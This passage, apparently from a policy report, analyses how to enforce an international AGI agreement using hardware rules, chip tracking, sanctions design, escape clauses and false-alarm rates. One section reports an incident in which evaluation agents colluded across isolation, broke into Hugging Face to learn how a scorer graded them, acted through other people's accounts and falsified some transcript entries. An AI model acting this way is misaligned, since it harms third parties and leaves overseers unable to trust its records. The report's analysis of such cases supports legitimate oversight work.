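A shared update also lets an approver threaten everyone's chips. If an extension needed all five signatures, Arland could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. Aarne and Petrie think this would be especially dangerous if the refusing state had already freed its own chips from the rules, because it could then disable everyone else's. Requiring fewer signatures makes such threats harder to carry out, but it also makes it easier for a few members to keep the old rules in force on their own chips after everyone has agreed to stricter ones.

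| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Members who must refuse in order to lock all the chips | Members who could keep the old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

Three signatures seem a sensible compromise for the Accord. A majority rule protects less well with only three approvers, because any two can threaten to block the extension and make demands of the third. Some governments might welcome such a veto, since it would let states that are behind in AI insist on more safety or a share of the benefits.

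The baseline ruleset would make expiry less drastic. It might allow any computation on a small cluster of chips, and let larger clusters keep running models that the approvers had already cleared. Dunmere's hospitals could keep using Arland's AI services, so Dunmere would be more willing to let Arland's permits expire. Arland would lose less income but could not continue its training run. Aarne and Petrie warn that a baseline ruleset would be very difficult to build into early versions.

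They also consider a ratchet, under which the rules can only become looser. Arland might join more readily if it knew the others could never use an update to impose stricter rules on it. But the members would have to start with very strict rules, since they could not add more when a new danger appeared.

### When one state escapes the rules

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset that chips enforce automatically, even though the agreement relies on a promise to retaliate. If Arland breaches the agreement, Belmark can drop its own limits as soon as it finds out, so Arland gains only a small lead. Under a ruleset, Belmark's chips would keep blocking large training runs after Arland had escaped the rules. Belmark might need a long time to remove the restrictions, while Arland pulled further ahead.

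In the stability inequality, a longer lead means a higher w. In the table, the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1 and a one-sided escape raises w to 0.9, an invented figure. Arland defects if the value of defection is above 1.

| Situation | w | Value of defection if V = 2 | Value of defection if V = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification with quick detection | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Arland's original plan | 0.7 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
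| One-sided escape from a ruleset | 0.9 | 1.62 | 1.22 |

With V = 1.5, the highest value that Aarne and Petrie think reasonable, Arland would keep to the Accord in the first two situations but not in the third. With V = 2, Arland would gain 0.62 from an escape and lose only 0.5 from the closing of the markets, so sanctions would not deter it even if they were certain.

These figures assume that the escape succeeds, but a ruleset is meant to make most attempts fail. Suppose a failed attempt leaves Arland inside the Accord but with closed markets, and it gets 0.5. If the other members would also close their markets after a successful escape, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 81%. If they would be too frightened to punish a successful escape, the threshold falls to 45%. If nobody punishes failed attempts, any chance of success makes trying worthwhile. Enforced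 rules therefore still depend on a credible threat to punish those who try to escape them.

A weakness of verification is that states would keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power, which they could switch to forbidden projects overnight, so a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast and dangerous race. But fear of that race would help hold the agreement together. A rise in the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.3 would be enough to keep Arland in the agreement.

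Aarne and Petrie allow that a ruleset would be more stable in one case, where a state might gain a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe by breaking the rules too briefly for anyone to respond. If chips reported almost continuously, the state would have to succeed within perhaps a few hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. The Accord is more exposed to this risk because its inspectors need four months to find the data center. If faster AI progress cut Arland's schedule from twelve months to three, retaliation would come too late, and only chips that blocked the run would help.

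### How small a data center inspectors can find

Permits do nothing about chips that lack the mechanism, including most of those already in use, so inspectors have to find these some other way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI hardware into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to such sites, and finding hidden chips. It defines the "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of computing power below which a measure stops working.

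In their analysis, finding hidden chips is the hardest of the three tasks. In one study, public satellite images reliably revealed data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers often use as a unit. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings, though intelligence agencies may be better at spotting them. If the owner is trying to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice. The other two tasks are easier because inspectors can monitor known chips one by one and very few companies can make advanced chips.

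This matters for any sanction whose trigger is a fixed amount of computing. The proposed treaties that they reviewed would ban training runs above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so reaching each limit would take about this long:

| Limit on a training run (operations) | With 1,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
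|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A state could exceed the strictest limit in about a month at a site far too small for satellites to identify. The loosest limit is much easier to police, because breaking it within a year takes close to 100,000 chips.

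However, better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to train a dangerous model. If the amount halved every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^26 in a little over three years, and 10,000 chips could then train it in ten months. The run would be legal if the Accord kept its trigger at 10^27. Lowering the trigger to 10^26 would make the run a breach, but the inspectors might not find it. The members would have to lower the trigger over time, while they could still find most of the older chips and bring them under control.

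### How much of the hardware exists

No chip yet has the full set of features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they were to use. Governments can already inspect data centers and restrict chip exports. Tracking a chip's location by timing its signals needs some engineering but no basic research. FlexHEG, tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations and built-in off-switches still need research and development. Training runs that start only when several governments have signed are "speculative", and nobody has built a prototype.

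Ansari cites an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the chips into use. If the leading chipmakers had started in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and the spring of 2034.

Some of the parts already exist. The H100 contains secret keys from the factory and can prove which built-in software it is running. Researchers at RAND have described a license whose expiry would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance, and compared it to a system Intel already used to sell extra processor features. But protections good enough for cloud customers may not withstand a government with physical possession of the chips. Ansari thinks the realistic goal is hardware that lets inspectors detect tampering, rather than hardware that nobody can break into.

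A working off-switch would also face political resistance. As Ansari notes, whoever controls it gains power over every country that relies on the chips, and many governments would not accept that. Proposals for several countries to share control exist only in outline. Nvidia opposes putting "kill switches" in exported chips and argues that secret backdoors are dangerous vulnerabilities, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

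The US Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. In November 2026, negotiators were discussing whether to include it in the annual defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It also accepts periodic audits in place of electronic tracking, as Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

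The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. In the Accord, such tracking might lead the inspectors to Arland's data center sooner, but it would not stop the chips.

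### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments may come to do much of their work through AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow orders unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It calls this a "self-executing" commitment, because the agent's refusal needs no decision by a court or another government.

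A refusal prevents a breach without punishing anyone. If Arland's officials told such an agent to plan the secret training run and it refused, they would lose only its help. They could give the work to people instead, although more people would then know the secret.

AI agents might be more useful for making punishers impose the sanctions they promised. If agents cleared Corvia's exports, they would block chips bound for Arland even if the trade minister quietly told customs not to enforce the sanctions. The minister could put human officials back in charge, but Corvia gains only about 0.03 by continuing the sales, so the sales would stop if Corvia lost more than that by replacing the agents.

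The proposal assumes that agents can apply a treaty to situations its drafters did not foresee. States must also settle how the agents should interpret the text, and preferably accept responsibility for what the agents do. The article leaves open whether this is technically and legally feasible. It considers only agents that states deploy, so it would not cover a secret project run by Arland's leading AI company.

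The main objection to treaty-following agents is that a government planning a breach would use a different agent. Checking an agent's design might be less intrusive than reading all its orders, but other governments would also have to confirm that Arland was not running other agents elsewhere, and they could not do that if the agents were in an unregistered data center. Treaty-following agents would therefore do more to keep Corvia's public customs service honest than to stop Arland's secret project.

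### A superintelligence that punishes its makers

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a defector's own superintelligence might punish it once other states no longer can. In this proposal, governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this from its training data. If it broadly shared human values, it would understand treachery, and it might punish the people who broke a promise by building it, or refuse to reward them.

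This could deter Arland even if Arland were not sure it would happen. If the system left Arland with nothing after a victory, a 21% chance of punishment would lower the value of defection from 1.26 to 1. If the system only returned Arland to its position inside the Accord, the chance would have to be about 41%.

The argument assumes that the system learns of the agreement and the breach, cares about them, and has the power to act against its makers. The system must also want to punish a breach that it can no longer prevent. Like a strict enforcement board, it would need to value punishing past breaches as an end in itself, or expect later agreements worth protecting.

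One objection is that Arland would train the punisher, and its engineers would try to build a system that served Arland and ignored promises to other states. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy, so building it would be disastrous for its makers too, and he hopes that most of them would see this. That may persuade a cautious government, but Arland's leaders put the risk of catastrophe at only 10% and are unlikely to think that a system built to obey them is dangerous. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally".

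## What rigid sanctions cost in flexibility

A rule that stops Corvia's trade minister from sparing a good customer also stops the minister from sparing Arland when punishment would be a mistake. It is hard to allow only the good exceptions, because a government that wants to back down for a bad reason will usually claim to have a good one. In an AGI coalition, good reasons could include these:

- The breach is minor or accidental. A university might expand its data center and forget to register it.
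- The technical threshold is out of date. In ten years, ordinary medical research might need more computing power than the limit allows.
- The members urgently need the offender's help, for example to contain an epidemic or a large cyberattack.
- The penalty would start a war.

The drafters can write exceptions for the cases they foresee, but they won't foresee every case. Halac and Yared, who study rules for government budgets, note that no constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best.

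A rigid rule does harm only when the members have to apply it, for example after a mistake or a breach by a government that no threat could have deterred. The members therefore want a rule that allows an exception for a rare disaster but still leaves Arland fairly sure a breach would be punished.

### An override at a price

Rogoff's strict central banker keeps inflation low but does too little when a large shock hits the economy. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann analyzed a remedy in which the government appoints a strict banker but keeps the power to overrule the bank. The government incurs a penalty if it uses this power, so overruling the bank is worthwhile only after an extreme shock.

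The same idea applies to sanctions. Suppose that closing their markets to Arland after a breach brings the four loyal members a combined benefit of b = 0.1, mostly by discouraging later breaches. It normally costs them c = 0.2. But in one case out of five, they are suffering a severe cyberattack that only Arland's AI systems can contain, and c rises to 0.9.

Members who are free to choose never punish, because c is always greater than b, while members bound by a rigid rule always do. If they can override the rule by giving up 0.5, perhaps by forfeiting a bond, they still punish in an ordinary case, where an override would save them only 0.1. In the crisis an override saves them 0.8, so they give up the 0.5 and spare Arland.

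| Rule | Chance of sanctions (q) | Value of defection to Arland | Members' average loss if Arland defects anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Override costing 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| No override | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Arland complies as long as q is above 0.52, so the members can make this exception without losing its compliance. The waivers Congress passed in 1998 were also overrides, but legislators lost almost nothing by passing them.

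Any override price between 0.1 and 0.8 would lead the members to the same decisions, and a lower price would save them more in a crisis. But Arland could offer to pay the members to override. If an override cost 0.2, Arland could buy one in an ordinary case for 0.1, and defection would be worth 1.18 to Arland. At a price of 0.5, Arland would have to pay 0.4, and defection would be worth only 0.94. The price has to be at least about 0.43 to keep Arland in the Accord.

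A defector can also try to create a crisis in which sanctions would hurt the other members badly. Before its breach, Arland might offer them cheap cyberdefense until they depended on it. If this raised the chance of a crisis from 20% to more than 48%, q would fall below 0.52 and Arland would defect. If Arland could make a crisis certain, it would be willing to spend up to 0.26 to do so. Disallowing the override in crises that the defector caused would not help much, because the sanctions would hurt the members just as badly whoever was to blame.

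Lohmann's model suggests a better defense. Her central banker knows when the government is about to overrule the bank, and gives way just enough to prevent it. An enforcement board could likewise reduce the sanctions in a crisis. Suppose that their benefits and costs shrink in proportion to the sanctions imposed. The full sanctions would leave the members 0.8 worse off, so the board imposes just under 63% of them. The members then lose slightly less than the 0.5 that an override would cost, so they let the sanctions stand. Arland loses about 0.31, so defection is worth 0.95 even if Arland has made the crisis certain. This defense fails only if Arland can cause a crisis so bad that c exceeds about 1.06.

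Expecting an override can also make one more likely. If companies in Dunmere assume that the members will override the sanctions, they won't look for other suppliers of AI services, and c in an ordinary case might be 0.7 instead of 0.2. Punishing would then leave the members worse off by a net 0.6, so they would give up 0.5 to override the sanctions, as the companies expected. Fixed exchange rates that a government may abandon in an emergency have the same weakness, because traders who expect a devaluation can make it too expensive for the government to hold the rate.

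### A minimum penalty with freedom above it

An override lets the members choose whether to punish. They could also leave the severity of the penalty partly open. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) studies how much freedom to leave a decision-maker who is tempted to choose wrongly but will know more when the time comes. Its main example is a person who wants to save but is tempted to spend, and who will learn later how badly he needs the money. Nobody else can check that need, so a rule cannot depend directly on it.

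They found that the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings. If the distribution of possible needs meets a fairly mild condition, the best rule is that minimum alone, and the person is free to save more. They also applied the same mathematics to a government that likes spending more than its citizens do, and there the best rule is a cap on spending.

For a coalition, the equivalent is a minimum penalty. Let x be the severity of the sanctions, from 0 to 1, and 1 − x the trade that a government keeps with Arland. When the members write the rule, they want to maximize

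θ ln(1 − x) + ln x,

where θ measures how badly the government will need the trade. When the breach comes, the government learns θ but gives the penalty only a weight of β, which is less than 1. Left alone, it would maximize θ ln(1 − x) + β ln x. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

The best minimum is then the penalty that the members would want, on average, in the cases where the minimum makes a difference:

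| Weight the government gives the penalty (β) | Best minimum penalty (x) | Cases in which the government chooses more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 14% |
| 0.5 or less | 0.50 | none |

A more strongly tempted government needs a higher minimum penalty and less room for judgment, because it would ask for leniency that no real need could justify. The minimum can still be too high. With β = 0.6 and the most urgent need, θ = 1.5, the rule requires a penalty of 0.48, while the members would want 0.40 and the government would choose 0.29.

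This calculation leaves out deterrence. Arland complies only if it expects more than 52% of the full penalties, so the members would have to set the minimum above that level, whatever they thought of their own governments' self-control.

Ambrus and Egorov later corrected two of the original results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best rule sometimes makes the decision-maker waste resources, even in the most urgent case. An override that wastes resources does this, so one rule can include both a minimum penalty and such an override.

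### Escape clauses in treaties

Flexibility can also make governments more willing to sign. Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend its promises without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments want such clauses and why a government must give something up to use one.

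In their model, two governments have promised each other low tariffs. Every year, lobbying at home makes breaking the promise more or less tempting, and neither government can predict how tempting it will be in later years. A government that uses the escape clause pays a penalty and returns to low tariffs the next year. It has three choices:

1. It keeps its promise if breaking it would bring less than the penalty.
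2. It pays the penalty and escapes for a year if breaking the promise would bring more than that.
3. It leaves for good if both the temptation and the penalty exceed what future cooperation is worth to it.

If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments will use it routinely, and if it is too high, they will leave the agreement in bad years. With a moderate penalty, cooperation survives shocks that would otherwise end it. Governments pay the penalty voluntarily to show that they intend to keep cooperating, so the institution only has to confirm the payment.

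Rosendorff and Milner did not test the model statistically, but they offer some supporting facts. American law has an escape clause that lets an industry ask for temporary protection, though it is fairly hard to use. From 1975 to 1990 there were 92 such cases, and 13 industries received protection. Complaints that foreign firms are "dumping" goods at unfairly low prices usually burden a government less, and governments worldwide have used them more than two thousand times since 1970. The two figures cover different places and periods, so the comparison is rough.

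Escape clauses also make the first agreement easier to reach. Governments bargain hardest over terms that will bind them for decades, so a treaty that everyone expects to last can be hard to conclude. Corvia has less to fear from signing if it knows it can escape its duty to punish in an emergency.

This escape clause needs to cover only the Accord's duty to punish, not its computing limit. A country that raises tariffs for a year can lower them again, leaving its partners roughly where they started, but a member that escaped the computing limit for a year could finish a training run and gain a decisive advantage. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control treaties, such as the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, have no escape clause of this kind.

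### Settling after a breach

Even without an override or an escape clause, the members and Arland can negotiate a new deal. In an ordinary case, the sanctions would leave Arland 0.5 worse off and the members 0.1 worse off, so both sides would gain by cancelling them. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (2004), a working paper on climate agreements, describes how an offender can escape punishment by pointing this out to the others.

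A settlement would save the two sides 0.6 in total. If they split this equally, Arland would pay the members 0.2 and keep its data center. The members would be 0.2 better off than if they ignored the breach, and 0.3 better off than if they punished it. But defection would then be worth 1.06 to Arland, so Arland would breach if it expected a reasonable settlement. The threat deters Arland only if it expects less than 40% of the savings.

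Such deals are harder to reach when members must forfeit something to override the sanctions. If they must forfeit 0.5 to spare Arland, they will want at least 0.4 from it, and Arland would do better to comply. A settlement that closes the data center is also much less dangerous, because it leaves Arland with no more than it had inside the Accord, and without the money it spent on the project. The treaty could therefore allow negotiations over how Arland returns to the rules but not over whether it does.

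Economists have also looked for punishments that nobody would want to renegotiate. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) considers two players who meet repeatedly. It defines an arrangement as weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another it could lead to. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −1.

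The usual threat in such games is that both players will cheat forever after one of them does. This threat is not renegotiation-proof, because both would rather forget the offense and get 2 each. In Farrell and Maskin's solution, the offender does penance by cooperating for a round while the other player cheats. The offender gets −1 and the victim gets 3, so the victim doesn't want to cut the punishment short. The offender accepts because refusing would restart the penance. The offender gains 1 by cheating and loses 3 in the penance, so a patient player doesn't cheat. Günther, in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found and repaired an incorrect step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem. The conditions they gave for such punishments still hold.

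The method doesn't work in every game, and in a variant of rock, paper, scissors that Farrell and Maskin analyze, no punishment survives renegotiation. Very unequal agreements can also be fragile. In their model of two firms that compete on price, the firms can share the whole monopoly profit only if each gets nearly a third of it. By analogy, if an AGI coalition gave one member very little, there might be no penalty that would hurt that member and that the others would still want to impose.

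Adding members makes the problem worse. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extends the argument to environmental treaties with many countries. In a simple case, each country that cuts pollution pays C and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of B. If all N countries cut pollution, each gets NB − C. If one has cheated, the others punish it by polluting while it does penance alone, and each of them gets B. They prefer punishing to forgiving only if B is at least NB − C, which means

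N ≤ 1 + C/B.

Barrett concludes that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. With B = 3 and C = 4, at most two countries can sustain it. With B = 1 and C = 149, 150 countries can, but each gains only 1 after subtracting C. In a group of five, C would have to be at least four times B, so each member's net gain could be at most a quarter of C.

The Accord would have this weakness if its only penalty were that everyone dropped the computing limit. The four loyal members would be starting a dangerous race to punish one offender, so they would be tempted to forgive the offender. With trade sanctions and chip cutoffs, the members can target Arland and keep their own limits. Barrett points to a similar contrast between the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change,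 which has no comparable restriction.

The most direct way to prevent a settlement is to make the penalty a payment to the punishers. If Arland had to pay the four members 0.3, forgiving the payment would cost them as much as it saved Arland, so no deal could leave both sides better off. But, like a forfeited deposit, the money would reward the members for a false accusation. Sending it to an outside fund would make a settlement possible again, because Arland could offer the members 0.1 to drop a fine they would never receive, so the fund would need its own right to refuse the deal.

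### An assurance that the penalties will end

The inequality for Arland can include Schelling's point that many threats work only with a promise attached. Let u be the chance that Arland suffers the sanctions even though it complies, whether by mistake or because its rivals want to hold it back. Complying is then worth 1 − uS, and Arland stays in the Accord when

V(1 − d)w − qS < 1 − uS.

With the usual numbers, this means q − u must exceed 0.52. If q is 0.8, u must be below 0.28. A change that makes sanctions more likely after a breach therefore doesn't help if it makes them more likely by the same amount when there is no breach.

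The same problem arises after a breach. Suppose the members have just closed their markets and will lift the sanctions if Arland shuts down its data center. If Arland does so after a month, it loses about 0.06 and ends up with 0.94. It gets only 0.76 if it carries on, so it stops. Now suppose the sanctions last eight months whatever Arland does. Stopping is then worth only 0.5, so Arland continues its training run. Both kinds of sanctions deter a breach, but only sanctions that members will lift when Arland stops can end a breach that has already begun.

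The political scientist Reid Pauly examines this problem in *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), the introduction to a book on attempts to stop nuclear weapons programs. He describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise to withhold punishment less so. He gives three reasons why a government may fear punishment even if it complies, and a remedy for each:

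| Why the target doubts the assurance | Pauly's remedy | What the Accord's members could do |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has several demands and may punish over another one | Separate the demands | Tie the penalties to the computing limit alone |
| Several governments can punish, and one may not stop | Control possible spoilers | End all four members' penalties together |
| A concession may reveal something that invites new threats | Tell the target what one already knows | Give Arland the inspectors' full report |

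Iraq is Pauly's clearest example of failure. After the Gulf War, it destroyed its weapons programs and let inspectors in, but did not reveal everything about its past work. During the 1990s its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. According to Pauly, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In the 2003 talks with Libya, by contrast, the United States and Britain kept out those likely to derail the talks and shared their intelligence about Libya's nuclear purchases. Libya gave up its program. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, which has probably made similar assurances harder to believe.

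Pauly's case studies cover four countries, and one episode shows the limits of his argument. Iran scaled back its weapons work in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. A severe enough threat can apparently make up for a weak assurance, but Iran continued some of the work in less visible ways.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the credibility of a government's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. A new coalition has no such reputation. Belmark would also benefit from keeping its closest rival weak, so Arland has good reason to doubt a promise that lets Belmark decide when the sanctions end.

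Automatic sanctions can ease this doubt or deepen it. A rule with no procedure for ending the penalties, like the Glenn Amendment, binds the members to punish Arland and offers it nothing in return for stopping. But if the penalties also end automatically, Arland doesn't have to trust Belmark's intentions.

### Two European rules for ending sanctions

By late 2025, European Union governments had been renewing their economic sanctions against Russia every six months for about ten years, and all of them had to agree to each renewal. Any government could therefore end the sanctions by refusing to renew them. In January 2025, Hungary withheld its agreement until a few days before the deadline, and gave it after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March, the other governments took several people off the sanctions list to win Hungary's vote.

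The freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central bank reserves depended on the same renewals until December 12, 2025, when EU governments banned the return of the reserves under a treaty clause for economic emergencies. The clause requires only a qualified majority (15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the population). Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban. It has no six-month deadline, so one government can no longer release the money by withholding its vote. The ban lasts broadly until Russia has ended its war against Ukraine and paid for the damage.

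Under the old rule, Russia could hope for relief without changing its behavior, because it needed only one friendly government. The new rule removes that hope, but it also weakens the assurance that compliance would bring relief. Nobody has settled how much Russia would have to pay, and EU leaders were openly discussing how to use the reserves to finance Ukraine, so Russia may well doubt that it would get the money back even if it met the conditions.

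The Accord's four loyal members could copy either rule or end the penalties automatically:

| Rule for the Accord | Who can end the penalties early | Who can prolong them after Arland complies |
|---|---|---|
| All four must agree to renew them | Any one member, at the renewal date | Only all four together |
| Three must vote to end them | Any three members | Any two members |
| They end when inspectors confirm compliance, unless three members vote to keep them | The inspectors | Any three members |

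Requiring all four to renew the penalties would be less risky than it looks if the first term lasted longer than about four months, which is how long it takes for Arland's losses to exceed its gain from defecting. A six-month term would deter Arland even if Corvia then refused to renew, but a three-month term would not.

Under the automatic ending, Belmark would need the support of two other members to prolong the penalties, and Corvia could not end them alone. The rule depends on what inspectors can confirm. They can see that Arland has switched off the data center, but they can't be sure that it has deleted every copy of the models it trained there. If the treaty demanded proof of deletion, Arland could never meet the condition for ending the penalties. The members would do better to require acts that inspectors can check, such as handing over the chips, and to restore the penalties at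 once if Arland used the models again.

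## False triggers and accidental escalation

A false trigger sets off a sanction when no member has defected. The inspectors who confirm that Arland has ended a breach could also report one that never happened. They might mistake an ordinary data center for a training site, a company might forget to register a new building, or a rival might plant evidence. Under an automatic rule, the markets close without anyone having to check first whether the accusation makes sense.

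### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose each member has a 2% chance of defecting in a given year. Inspectors detect 90% of defections, and each year they wrongly accuse 5% of the members that comply. (These rates are invented, since no such inspectors exist.) Among 1,000 members, 20 would defect in a year and the inspectors would catch 18. They would also accuse 49 of the 980 that complied. Only 18 of the 67 accusations, or about 27%, would be correct.

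If each compliant member independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, a coalition of ten has about a 40% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95^10). The Accord's five members could expect one roughly every four years.

As the threat of sanctions deters more defection, a larger share of triggers are false. If the threat cuts the chance of defection to 0.2%, only two of 1,000 members defect, but the inspectors still accuse about 50 that comply, so only about 3.5% of triggers are real.

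This makes it hard to leave the response to anyone's judgment. The strictest enforcement board described earlier would close the markets if it thought a breach was at least 12% likely, so it would act on an alarm with a 27% chance of being real but not on one with a 3.5% chance. If deterrence worked, the board would therefore learn to ignore alarms, and members who noticed might start defecting again. An automatic rule would avoid this cycle by acting on the alarms anyway, but nearly all the members it punished would be innocent.

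False alarms do surprisingly little damage to deterrence itself. Arland complies if q, the chance of sanctions after a breach, exceeds u, the chance of suffering them while complying, by more than 0.52. With the rates above, the difference is 0.85. The members can therefore demand stronger evidence, even if the inspectors then miss more breaches:

| Trigger | Breaches detected | Compliant members accused each year | Real alarms if 2% defect | Real alarms if 0.2% defect | q − u |
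|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 20% | 9% | 1% | 0.79 |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 27% | 3.5% | 0.85 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.5% | 74% | 22% | 0.70 |

The strict trigger misses almost a third of breaches but still deters Arland. With ten compliant members, it lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm from 40% to about 5%.

Some false alarms might be deliberate. Schelling mentioned work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a third party could provoke a war between two others with an act whose source was unclear. Belmark would gain if the other members shut out its closest rival, and under an automatic rule it could bring that about just by deceiving the inspectors.

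### An ambiguous attack in July 2026

Suppose the Accord also closed its markets to any member whose AI systems attacked computers in another member state. A real incident in July 2026 shows how hard this clause would be to apply. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

In August, the evaluation nonprofit METR published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer graded their tests. They joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

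It took about a week after the break-in to establish whose agents were responsible. The dates come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 | A security alert at OpenAI reveals unexpected behavior by its agents, with no known link to Hugging Face |
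| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Nobody could have applied the clause correctly before July 20. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) named two possibilities, a commercial model with broken safeguards or an unrestricted, freely downloadable one, and neither was right. The agents had also worked through other people's accounts. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four outside services, including one they used to relay their activity. Early traces might therefore have pointed to an innocent company, perhaps in another country.

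If the Accord's seven-day period had started with Hugging Face's announcement, it would have ended on July 23, two days after OpenAI came forward. A government trying to hide an attack would not have come forward.

Both companies are American, so a clause about attacks on other members would not have covered this one. If Hugging Face had been in another member state, the result would have depended on the wording:

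| What the clause punishes | Would it have fired? | Against whom? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that a member's government orders | No | Nobody |
| An attack by any AI system that a company in a member state operates | Yes | The United States |
| A government's failure to require reasonable precautions | Perhaps | The United States, if its rules were too weak |

International law is closest to the first wording. A state is not usually responsible for what a private company does unless it directs or controls the company, although it may have a duty to prevent some kinds of harm. But if the Accord excused every accident, Arland could order an attack and call it a failed test. The second wording removes that excuse but would also punish a country for something its government neither ordered nor knew about.

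Inspectors would need reliable records to tell an accident from an order. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The Accord's inspectors would need access that did not depend on the accused company's goodwill.

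A clause with the second wording might also be triggered often. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents involving agents across all the major AI companies. Many of these were probably much less serious, but if even a few each year counted as attacks, markets would keep closing over accidents. The members would do better to have such an attack trigger an immediate investigation and to reserve automatic penalties for unregistered data centers.

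### Retaliation and racing

If Arland is guilty, it can end the penalties by switching off its secret data center, but if it is innocent, it must prove that no such site exists anywhere on its territory, while losing about 0.06 a month. It might retaliate by cutting off Dunmere's AI services, partly to discourage further false accusations. The other members, who still believe the inspectors, would probably see this as a sign of guilt and respond more harshly.

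Arland might also start racing because the members have already imposed the full penalties and can't punish it further. An innocent Arland then gets only 0.5 by complying, but 0.76 by beginning the training run that the inspectors accused it of.

The members can avoid this by holding some penalties back. If the first set lowers Arland's payoff by 0.2 and a real breach would lower it by another 0.3, Arland gets 0.8 from complying and 0.76 from defecting, so it complies. The members must always keep more than 0.26 of penalties in reserve, because that is how much defection beats cooperation before any penalties.

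Penalties with no end date could tempt a member to race even if it never wanted to defect. Suppose Arland values winning at only 1.5, so that defection is worth 0.95 and it would comply without any threat. After a false trigger, the penalties reduce its payoff by 0.25 in the first year and by another 0.25 later, unless it wins the race and can force the others to lift them. Complying is then worth 0.5 and racing about 0.60.

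### When two automatic systems meet

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling wanted to know whether each man's fear would increase the other's.

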